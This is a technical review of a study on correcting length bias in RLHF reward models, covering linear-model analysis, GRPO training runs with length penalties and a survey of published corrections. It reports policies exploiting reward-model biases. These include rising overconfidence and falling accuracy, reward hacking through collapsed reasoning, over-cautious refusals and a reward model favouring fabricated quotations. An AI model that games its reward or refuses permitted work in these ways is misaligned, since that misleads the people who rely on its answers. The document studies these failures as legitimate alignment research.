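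Changing the reward's scale can greatly affect training. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a sampling method that can accidentally multiply the reward but not the KL penalty. Its simulations varied the multiplier from 1/16 to 64. With multipliers above 1, the policy reached a higher raw reward, but the original objective, which includes the KL penalty, began to fall after about 70 steps. With multipliers below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward.

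Removing length bias exactly, though, may change the scale only slightly. If length has a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 with the reward, roughly the average for the five reward models discussed earlier, it accounts for about 1 per cent of the reward's variance. Assuming length is unrelated to the other features, removing it and restoring the scale would increase the other weights by only half a per cent. The increase was 22 per cent in the first example because length accounted for a third of the variance.

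### When the footprint rotates

The paper's earlier description of corrections as "rotating" optimisation pressure is literally true if training holds the KL divergence constant.

For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the divergence is

KL = ½ mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ accounts for how unusual a combination of features is under the reference policy. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, responses that are both long and confident are rare. Raising both averages by 0.1 therefore requires three times as much KL divergence as raising length by 0.1 and lowering confidence by the same amount.

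One can remove the correlations from the formula by *whitening* the features, which means combining them into new ones that are uncorrelated and have unit variance under the reference policy. In these coordinates the footprint becomes

u = Σ^(−1/2) m,

and the divergence is half its squared length, KL = ½|u|². If training keeps KL constant, the length of u cannot change. The correction can only change its direction, so the footprint rotates.

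If β stays constant instead, the footprint can change in both direction and size. In the worked example, the whitened footprint turns by about 38 degrees and becomes 12 per cent shorter, while KL drops from 0.081 to 0.0625. Restoring the original KL multiplies every average by 1.14, the same factor as restoring the scale of the reward. The factors match because KL in this model equals E[r²]/(2β²) when the audit data come from the reference policy. With other audit data, the factors can differ.

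A rotation away from length can move the policy towards quality or towards another bias. It can also reverse the conclusion about a positive correlation. With ρ₁₂ = +0.5, removing length at constant β lowered average confidence from 0.375 to 0.25, but it also cut the KL divergence by more than half. Restoring the divergence to its original value multiplies the averages by 1.52, raising confidence to 0.379, slightly above where it began. The correction therefore reduces both biases at constant β but leaves confidence almost unchanged at constant KL.

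### Penalties that overshoot

A penalty larger than the reward's original reliance on length leaves a negative weight on length, so the reward now favours short responses. The table continues the worked example, keeping the correlation at −0.5 and β at 4.

| Weight subtracted from length | Weight left on length | Average length | Average confidence | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
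| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.30 | 0.375 | 0.106 |

Subtracting up to 1 raises confidence by weakening the length reward, which holds confidence down. Subtracting more than 1 rewards brevity, which raises confidence further. A partial correction still causes a shift, because in the linear model half the subtraction produces half the change in confidence.

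With a penalty this large, confidence can rise above the reference policy's level even if the reward model has no preference for it. When the weight on confidence is zero and 2 is subtracted from length, average confidence is 0.125, purely because short responses tend to be confident. It would be wrong to call the penalty a correction that exposed a second bias in the reward model, since the penalty itself produced the exaggerated confidence.

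Rescaling partly offsets an overshoot. The mean squared reward in the last row is 3.4, compared with 2.6 originally, so restoring the scale shrinks every weight by about 13 per cent. Average confidence is then 0.33, still well above its starting value of 0.125.

Lamparth and colleagues may have overshot in their language-model training runs, because they set the penalty coefficient by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Their strongest penalty reduced responses to an average of 170 tokens, compared with 204 after training without a penalty and 192 before training. The drop below the starting length is consistent with a new reward for brevity but doesn't prove there was one, because average length also fell below the reference level in the worked example when the correction removed the weight exactly.

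Developers can overshoot even when they estimate the coefficient carefully, because the weight estimated on audit data may differ from the one that matters in training. This is partly because audit data combine many prompts. In the earlier example of requests about a capital city and how a bill becomes law, a line fitted to all four responses has a slope of about 1.5 points per 100 words. Subtracting that slope would widen the shorter explanation's lead over the longer one from 1 point to about 2.5, strengthening a preference for brevity that already existed within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also define a projection based on the centred version of reliance.

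Curvature in the reward causes a similar problem. In another of their simulated settings, the reward includes both length and its square, each with a coefficient of 1. The audit responses are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter than the reference policy's. In that range the reward mostly falls as length increases, so the estimated weight on length is −1.40, although it would be +1 on audit data centred on the reference policy. The correction subtracts this negative weight, which increases the reward for length. The policy's responses become longer, and the second feature rises by 0.21 because it is positively correlated with length.

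Overshooting can also begin in the preference data, as it did for the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. These models' length bias reversed to favour shorter responses, even though nobody had subtracted a length term from their scores. A length penalty on such a model would add to its preference for brevity wherever that preference also holds among the policy's own responses.

### The conditions for a shift

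In the linear model, correcting a reward for length leads to bias substitution through confidence only under certain conditions:

- The correction must change the weight on length by enough, relative to β, to alter the trained policy.
- Length and confidence must be correlated among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, or training must rescale the corrected reward while that reward still favours or disfavours confidence.
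- For confidence to rise at constant β when the correction removes a positive weight on length, longer responses must be less confident. With a positive correlation, it can rise only if rescaling more than offsets the fall.
- For confidence to end above the reference policy's level, it must have a positive covariance with the corrected reward. This can come from a weight on confidence itself, from another rewarded feature that is correlated with confidence, or from a penalty that has turned into a reward for brevity.
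- Expressed confidence must be spurious, and true reward must fail to improve.

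## What happened when a length penalty was added during training?

In the linear model, a length penalty can raise expressed confidence. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether the same happens in a real language model by training one with and without a penalty. With the strongest penalty, responses were a sixth shorter, stated confidence was slightly higher, and accuracy on trivia questions was 15 percentage points lower.

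### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions before the experiment. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which stayed fixed throughout. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests to language models. Instead of updating all of the policy's parameters, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. They used GRPO for 600 steps with groups of four responses and β = 0.02. The policy received

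r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each setting with four random seeds, making twelve runs.

At λ = 8, a response that is 50 tokens longer than another loses 4 points relative to it; at λ = 4, it loses 2. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a four-point lead means a 98 per cent chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response. The penalty at λ = 8 can therefore cancel a large difference in judged quality.

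The runs were short. The batch size was four, and if that means four responses, each step used one prompt and a whole run used about 600 prompts. Training also cut responses off at 256 tokens, and their average length was about 200, so the reward model probably scored some unfinished text.

### Measuring confidence

Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence by asking each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. They used a protocol published by Tian and colleagues in 2023, which has the model give one answer and its estimated probability of being correct in the same reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

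They report the average stated probability, the expected calibration error over ten confidence bins, and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC, which Leng and colleagues also reported, is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a policy states 0.9 for every correct answer and 0.7 for every wrong one, AUROC is 1. Adding 0.05 to every value changes calibration but leaves AUROC at 1. If the policy states 0.9 for every answer, AUROC drops to 0.5, the level of guessing.

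The policies took two further tests for other side effects. In the first, they answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with a single letter. The second was an "Are you sure?" test of sycophancy, in which a user challenges the policy's first answer. Its main measure is how often the policy changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Results

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the seeds and the test items.

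| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
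| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, calibration error and AUROC were all statistically significant. At λ = 4, responses were significantly shorter, but the signs of overconfidence were at or near the threshold for significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to using only four seeds and treat λ = 4 as an intermediate case.

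They classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution, which depends on treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature. They did not rate the policies' responses to requests like those in UltraFeedback, so the shorter responses may have been better or worse at the task the policies trained on. If confidence is instead treated as relevant to quality, the result is an overcorrection, because no other off-target feature changed significantly. Confidence did carry some information about correctness across questions (AUROC 0.72), but the definition of a spurious feature compares responses to the same prompt, which AUROC does not.

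Earlier evidence conflicted on whether a length penalty would increase or decrease sycophancy. The Reddit data suggested an increase. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other, which would suggest a decrease.

They found no significant change in how often the model gave up correct answers when challenged, and suggest that the rate was already too high to rise much. This is only partly convincing, since the model kept more than a third of its correct answers before training, so the rate had room to rise. The intervals are also wide enough to allow for a shift of several points, and the test measures whether the model gives in on facts, not whether it excuses a user's behaviour.

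### Lower accuracy accounts for most of the miscalibration

Without a length penalty, average confidence was 0.80 and exceeded accuracy by 0.24. At λ = 8, the gap was 0.43, with accuracy 0.15 lower and average confidence only 0.04 higher. The penalised policies were more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often.

The rise in confidence was also more consistent than the loss of accuracy. At λ = 8, the interval for confidence is 3 points wide, while the interval for accuracy is 23. With 1,000 questions, sampling error from the choice of questions would give an interval only about 6 points wide for a single run. Most of the remaining width must come from differences between seeds, so some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others. A small, steady rise in confidence does not easily explain such an uneven loss. A bootstrap with only four seeds to resample also tends to give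 intervals that are too narrow.

The figures at λ = 8 are also slightly inconsistent. The calibration error is 0.41, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.43, and rounding can't explain the difference. The error can't be smaller than the gap on the same set of answers, because it adds up the size of the gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

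One possible reason is that replies without a readable confidence count as wrong in the accuracy figure but are left out of the calibration figures. Lamparth and colleagues do not say how they scored such replies. In the other columns, the error and the gap differ by at most 0.01. If that is also true here, accuracy on the readable replies was about 0.43 or 0.44, and the unreadable ones account for only a few points of the fall in accuracy.

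### Was there a length bias to correct?

Lamparth and colleagues measured this reward model's length bias in a separate experiment, using 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Within prompts, the correlation between reward and length was 0.134 on AlpacaEval and 0.022 on GSM8K. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variance in reward.

The penalty needed to cancel this bias depends on how much rewards and lengths vary among responses to the same prompt, which the paper does not report for the training runs. If length has a standard deviation of 40 tokens and its correlation with reward is 0.134, a penalty with λ = 8 would exactly cancel the reward for length only if the reward had a standard deviation of about 24 points. For λ = 4, the reward's standard deviation would have to be about 12 points. Spreads this large seem unlikely, because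 a four-point difference already implies a near-certain preference. The penalties probably went well beyond removing the bias and rewarded brevity.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that reward rises almost linearly with length for short responses, rises more slowly for medium ones, and has little consistent relation to length for long ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the curve flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. The policy's responses averaged about twice that length, so a fixed penalty per token could easily exceed what the reward model was adding for length.

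By the paper's definition, a single-feature correction must reduce the absolute size of the reward's reliance on length. A penalty more than twice the original reliance fails this condition, because it replaces a preference for long responses with a larger preference for short ones. In the example above, λ = 8 would count as a correction only if the reward had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. The experiment still shows what a strong length penalty can do, which is useful because developers often choose these coefficients by hand. It is weaker evidence about what happens when developers remove a bias accurately.

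### Did the reward model's preference for confidence matter?

Training without a length penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the penalty, not RLHF alone, caused the later changes. It also means that training had not been exploiting confidence before the penalty was added, although Fein and colleagues found that this reward model gives hedged answers lower scores.

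In the worked example, a reward for length partly masked a preference for confidence. Here, length rose by only 12 tokens without a penalty, too little to mask much. The training prompts may offer a simpler explanation. They were ordinary requests, which give a policy little occasion to state a probability, unlike some of the prompts in Leng and colleagues' second run.

Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as pressure redirected from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the policy learned to be brief, and brief responses tend to sound more certain. The linear model predicts the same difference between the penalised and unpenalised policies under either explanation, whatever the reward's weight on confidence.

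If the reward favours confidence independently of length, confidence should end above its starting level even when average length has not changed. The runs at λ = 4 come close to this case because responses were on average only 4 tokens shorter than before training. Confidence was 0.82 in these runs, compared with 0.81 at the start, and the interval for the change includes zero.

All three settings fit the simpler account. Relative to the model before training, the policies changed by

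- +12 tokens and −0.01 in confidence at λ = 0
- −4 tokens and +0.01 at λ = 4
- −22 tokens and +0.03 at λ = 8.

To within rounding, confidence rises by about 0.0013 for every token that responses lose. A policy that had learned only to shorten its responses could produce this pattern. If that is what happened, making the reward model's scores independent of confidence would not have prevented the rise. However, the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest contribution from the reward model scoring confident responses higher, and the lengths and confidence values come from different prompts.

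### Why did accuracy fall?

Raising the length penalty from λ = 0 to λ = 4 caused about half of the drop in length seen at λ = 8, but only about a quarter of the drop in accuracy. Most of the accuracy loss came after responses became shorter than they had been before training.

Shorter responses can be less accurate because they leave out useful reasoning. This is a serious concern in mathematics, where the model works through the steps in its response, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test the penalised policies on mathematics. TriviaQA replies consist of an answer and a probability, so they should contain little reasoning to lose. The policies may have added explanations anyway, and the lengths of the replies would show whether they did. The stable MMLU score does not show whether shortening responses reduces accuracy, because a single-letter answer cannot get any shorter.

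The answer format may matter more. A policy trained to be brief might give a surname where the reference answer is a full name, or half of a two-part answer, and the judge might mark it wrong. The policy would still know the answer, which is consistent with the MMLU result. It would also remain confident in these answers, which would lower AUROC, so the drop in AUROC may not be independent evidence that the policy became worse at judging its own knowledge.

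Refusals may also have increased. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure them but consider an increase unlikely, for two reasons. A uniform rescaling of confidence could not have caused the drops in accuracy and AUROC, and the judge compared answers with reference answers instead of applying the reward model's criteria for quality. Neither reason rules out more refusals, because a refusal contains no correct answer and the judge would mark it wrong on any confidence scale.

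The experiment closest to this one did find refusals. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same form of length penalty with PPO to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The penalised policies' win rate still declined late in training, and their remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals through examples and did not measure them against unpenalised policies. The result supports the general claim that a length penalty leaves other faults open to exploitation, but it does not replicate the shift towards confidence, since excessive caution is closer to the opposite.

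The policies could also have moved towards a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of the same reward model by Wang and colleagues, who rewrote responses without changing their length. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model disfavoured, including invented supporting details, a fabricated quotation and triple spaces between words. The audit did not cover confidence, and Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model.

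### Reward scale inside GRPO

The penalty also changes the spread of rewards, which matters if GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues do not state whether their runs did so.

Suppose that, for one prompt, the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the response lengths have a standard deviation of 40 tokens. At λ = 8, the length term has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the scores and lengths are uncorrelated, the total reward has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3.2²), or about 4.4 points. Dividing by 4.4 instead of 3 cuts the reward model's influence on training by about a third.

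This would weaken any reward-model preference for confidence, so it cannot explain why confidence rose. It would also weaken the reward for good answers, but that cannot explain why accuracy fell to 0.41. Training with the reward model at full strength had left accuracy at 0.56, the same as before training, so losing part of that signal should not push accuracy 15 points below the starting level.

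Without the division, the reward model keeps its full influence and the length term is added on top. This makes the total reward larger relative to the KL penalty, so the policy may move further from the reference policy. This could have contributed to the fall in accuracy, especially if a few runs moved much further than the rest.

### Could the changes come from RLHF itself?

Lamparth and colleagues consider two further explanations from earlier research. One is that overconfidence is an ordinary result of training, since Hosking and colleagues (2024) reported preliminary evidence that RLHF makes responses more assertive. The runs without a length penalty are evidence against this, although 600 steps may be too few for the effect to appear.

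Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF distorts the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice answers, but that rescaling them with a single number largely corrects them. Rescaling stated confidence in a similar way would not work here because it could reduce the calibration error but would not change accuracy or AUROC.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

Testing smaller penalties would show whether the harm comes from the penalty overcorrecting. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing partial corrections whenever true reward fails to improve, but did not report such a test for this experiment. Developers could estimate how much the reward relies on length from several responses to each training prompt, then subtract a quarter, half and all of that estimate. If accuracy holds until the reward begins to favour brevity, the cause is the size of the penalty. TriviaQA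 alone would be a poor measure because ordinary training did not improve accuracy on it, so a partial correction may show no gain. Rating the policies' open-ended responses as well would help.

Training the policy on the length penalty alone, with the KL penalty unchanged, would test whether the reward model's preferences matter. If confidence rose and accuracy fell about as much as before for the same reduction in length, brevity would be enough to explain both changes. A second test would keep the reward model but first remove its preference for confident wording, for example with the method Leng and colleagues used to recalibrate reward models. If confidence then rose less at the same average length, that would be evidence of redirection.

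Researchers can test part of this without training. Besides correlating length with confidence within each question, as suggested earlier, they could ask the original model to answer briefly and measure its accuracy on TriviaQA. If the brief answers contain the same errors, reinforcement learning is not needed to explain them.

Researchers could isolate the effect of reward scale by running GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation and comparing policies at the same KL divergence. More seeds would show whether the loss of accuracy is typical or comes from a few failed runs. Failed runs are plausible because length penalties have caused collapse in reasoning training. So far, the evidence comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers.

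Re-examining the existing twelve policies would take the fewest resources. Reporting accuracy for each seed, counting refusals and unreadable replies, and having a person check the answers marked wrong would show whether the penalised policies gave false answers or only incomplete ones.

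## How do published bias corrections behave under optimisation?

In the GRPO experiment, Lamparth and colleagues set the length penalty by hand, and it was probably much larger than the bias it targeted. Many published corrections estimate the bias first and remove only that amount, which should make overshooting less likely. Lamparth and colleagues tested two of these methods by using corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. Each method improved the chosen responses for some reward models and made them worse for at least one.

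### Subtracting a length curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward as the sum of an unbiased score and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus with local regression, usually called LOESS:

1. Score a large set of responses and record their lengths.
2. For any given length, take the responses closest to it in length, for example the nearest third of the dataset.
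3. Fit a straight line to their scores, with more weight on the closest lengths, and read off its value at the given length.
4. Repeat the fit several times, each time giving less weight to responses whose scores are far from the curve.
5. Subtract the curve from the scores, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − r̂(length of y).

The reward model needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

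The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so the expected quality difference between two responses is zero whatever their lengths. If longer responses are better on average, the curve will include some of that quality and the subtraction will remove it. For such cases, Huang and colleagues add a constant that scales the subtraction up or down.

In the paper's own tests, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on the original RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points, and no model lost more than about one point. The tests also covered policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses, and the policy trained on these pairs. The policies were scored by their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline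 and a regression adjusts for length. In four combinations of policy and reward model, calibrated rewards gave win rates 7 to 10 points higher than uncalibrated ones. A simple penalty per character gained 3 to 8 points.

For a Llama-3-8B policy, for example, the win rate was 24 per cent before training, 42 per cent after training on the original rewards and 51 per cent after training on calibrated ones. Average response length was 2,404 characters with the original rewards and 1,867 with the calibrated ones. The average score on eight other benchmarks was 62.7 before training, 60.5 with the original rewards and 61.9 with the calibrated ones. These results show a benefit after real policy training. However, a loss on one benchmark may not show in an average over eight, and Huang and colleagues did not track confidence or sycophancy.

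### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of a response instead of its score. Just before the final layer, the reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. For length, they take concise and verbose correct answers to the same questions and average h over each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the probe direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

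h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

This has the same form as the projection in the linear model, with p·h in place of length. The two are not identical, because verbose answers differ from concise ones in more than word count. They may also be more repetitive or more explanatory, and removing p removes whatever the reward model represents along that direction.

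On RewardBench 2, the length probe lowered average accuracy across the five reward models from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. It cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, the one with the traditional preference for long text. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padded solutions in the mathematics test, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

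For the re-evaluation, Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 problems from GSM8K. They used the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested for bias.

On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more. The win rates below compare the responses chosen with and without the correction, so 50 per cent means no difference.

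| Reward model (AlpacaEval) | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
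| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the four newer models and stayed negative for the fourth, the AllenAI model. The average size of the correlation in these four models rose from 0.09 to 0.13, while for the DeBERTa model it fell by more than two thirds. The probe brought the correlation closer to zero for all five reward models, and its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent for four of them.

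| Reward model (GSM8K) | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | After probe | Accuracy, uncorrected | Calibration | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
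| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

On GSM8K, the newer models had almost no length preference within prompts, and calibration made them prefer longer solutions. Calibration lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the AllenAI model and by less than a point for the DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-8B models. Accuracy stayed the same for Skywork-Llama-8B and rose slightly for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The probe raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model. Accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points, so the GSM8K results do not confirm the improvements three of them showed on AlpacaEval.

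### Why calibration overshot in opposite directions

The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations can explain both tables. Approximate the length curve by a straight line. Let s_w be the slope of reward on length among responses to the same prompt, s_b the slope across prompt averages, and v the share of the variance in length that lies within prompts. The line fitted to all responses has slope

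s = v·s_w + (1 − v)·s_b.

Subtracting it leaves a within-prompt slope of

s_w − s = (1 − v)(s_w − s_b).

This is zero only if the two slopes are equal or all the variance in length lies within prompts. If prompts that draw long responses also have high average scores, s_b can exceed s_w. The subtraction is then too large and leaves a preference for short responses, as it did for the newer models on AlpacaEval.

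In mathematics, s_b is probably negative, because harder problems get longer solutions that are more often wrong. Suppose an easy problem has solutions of 50 and 70 words that both score 8, and a hard one has solutions of 150 and 170 words that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either problem, but a line fitted to all four solutions falls by about 4.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores puts the longer solution to each problem nearly one point ahead.

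The same reasoning may explain why calibration worked well in the DPO experiment, where the reward models also chose between responses to the same prompt. Both reward models came from a group that Huang and colleagues had identified as strongly length-biased. A pooled estimate removes much of a real bias when s_w is large, but when s_w is close to zero, most of what it removes comes from differences between prompts.

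The probe avoids this problem because it learns from long and short answers to the same question. So the test compares two kinds of fitting data as well as two methods. A length curve fitted to differences within each prompt would have been a fairer comparison. Three of the five people who wrote *Reward Bias Substitution* also helped develop the probe. The paper used a single untuned setting for calibration, as Huang and colleagues had done, and did not vary the constant that scales the subtraction.

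### Did the remaining length bias cause the losses?

The within-prompt correlation does not reliably predict whether the chosen responses got better. Calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest preference for short responses in the table, yet its win rate rose to 51.2 per cent. The probe almost eliminated the AllenAI model's preference for short responses, but the model's win rate fell to 46.2 per cent, the largest loss in the experiment. That preference may have helped screen out rambling responses from a small model, or the probe may have removed information about quality along with length.

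Calibration lowered the win rate for two reward models, and the probe lowered it for one. These failures cannot be classified under the definitions used here, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other off-target feature in the chosen responses. A failure is harmful substitution if such a feature shifted and overcorrection if none did. For the same reason, each improvement could be either a clean success or a contaminated one.

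The win rate is also an imperfect measure of true reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent when only the instruction about response length changed. A correction that changes the length of the chosen responses could therefore move the win rate by a point or two without changing response quality, and all the calibration results on AlpacaEval are within two points of 50 per cent.

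Best-of-N selection also depends only on how a reward model ranks the responses, so the test cannot show the effects of reward scale described earlier.

### Length balancing and adaptive correction

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained policies with PPO, so their results come closer to ordinary RLHF. They compared three corrections on WebGPT, using Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first balances the preference data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. The second, Odin, gives the reward model two output layers, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. It discards the length output before training the policy.

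The third is their own adaptive method, which keeps both outputs and learns from the prompt how much length should count:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + weight(x) · length score(x, y).

Length can then earn more reward when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation than when it asks for a single fact. The table compares each resulting policy with one trained on the uncorrected reward, with GPT-4o as the judge.

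| Correction | Reward model accuracy | Reward-length correlation | Mean tokens after PPO | Win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Length balancing | 59% | −0.11 | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45% |
| Odin | 58% | −0.07 | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63% | −0.02 | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28% |

The policy averaged 198 tokens before PPO, so balancing the data shortened its responses by more than a third. Balancing and Odin produced similar reward-length correlations, but the policies' responses differed in length by 81 tokens. As in the best-of-64 test, the correlation on a fixed dataset poorly predicted the effect of optimisation.

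The loss after balancing looks like overcorrection, because it was concentrated on prompts where people had preferred the longer response, with 20 per cent wins and 56 per cent losses. On the remaining prompts, wins and losses were nearly even, at 30 and 34 per cent. Shorter responses probably left out content that readers wanted, though GPT-4o may also favour longer text. Bu and colleagues did not measure other features such as confidence, so substitution remains possible.

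The adaptive method succeeded on the paper's measure of quality. Its policy beat the uncorrected policy while writing shorter responses, so a judge's preference for length cannot explain the result. The result could still be a contaminated success. The figures also appear to come from single training runs, without confidence intervals.

Results for the same correction can also vary between studies. Odin's developers reported that it improved policies at the same response length, while Bu and colleagues found no advantage when they compared policies at the same training step. Lamparth and colleagues cite a third study in which a policy trained with Odin did worse than the uncorrected one. That policy also did worse than the untrained policy, so the training run may have failed.

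### Reasoning, refusals and consistency

Penalising length is riskier when a model needs the extra text to work out its answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) as finding that an always-on length penalty in reasoning training led to reward hacking through collapsed reasoning.

A length penalty can lead training to favour guessing over reasoning on hard problems. Suppose 2,000 tokens of reasoning solve a problem 30 per cent of the time, a 100-token guess solves it 5 per cent of the time, and a correct answer scores one point. With a penalty of 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens, reasoning averages −0.10 points and guessing averages 0.03. If the penalty applied only to correct answers, reasoning would average 0.18 and guessing about 0.05.

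The result is closest to overcorrection, because the penalty suppresses something the policy needs. Strictly, the result falls outside the definitions, which apply only when the targeted feature is spurious. It is not evidence that the policy moved to a second bias.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao et al., 2025) reported the over-cautious refusals mentioned earlier. Lamparth and colleagues treat them as an unnamed case of substitution, but the case remains unclassified because there is no comparison with unpenalised policies to show whether the length penalty caused or increased the refusals.

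Africa and Mani (2026) found off-target misalignment after consistency training, which generally teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. Lamparth and colleagues cite this finding as another unnamed case. It resembles substitution because fixing one behaviour left or produced a fault elsewhere. But consistency training does not reduce a reward's reliance on a named feature, and incomplete coverage of the training data or a change of setting could explain the fault. The finding is an analogy to substitution that the definitions do not classify.

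### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had shown a clean success. To count, a work needed evidence that true reward rose in the optimised policy and that other spurious features did not shift.

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
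| True reward rose, off-target features not adequately tracked | 12 |
| Effect of the correction on true reward not measured or not isolated | 13 |

The five corrections that showed a fall include the calibration and probe methods, which failed only in the best-of-64 test, and length balancing as tested by Bu and colleagues. Length balancing also failed on one dataset, RLCD, in the earlier study by Singhal and colleagues. The corrected policy won only 44 per cent of comparisons on that dataset, even though balancing had barely reduced the correlation between reward and length. The failure is therefore unlikely to have come from removing too much of the length preference.

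The fifth correction is a length penalty for DPO that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. In one summarisation setting, the win rate fell from about 56 per cent to 45 per cent. They did not consider the fall statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each setting had a single training run, and changes in the other settings were within the margin of error.

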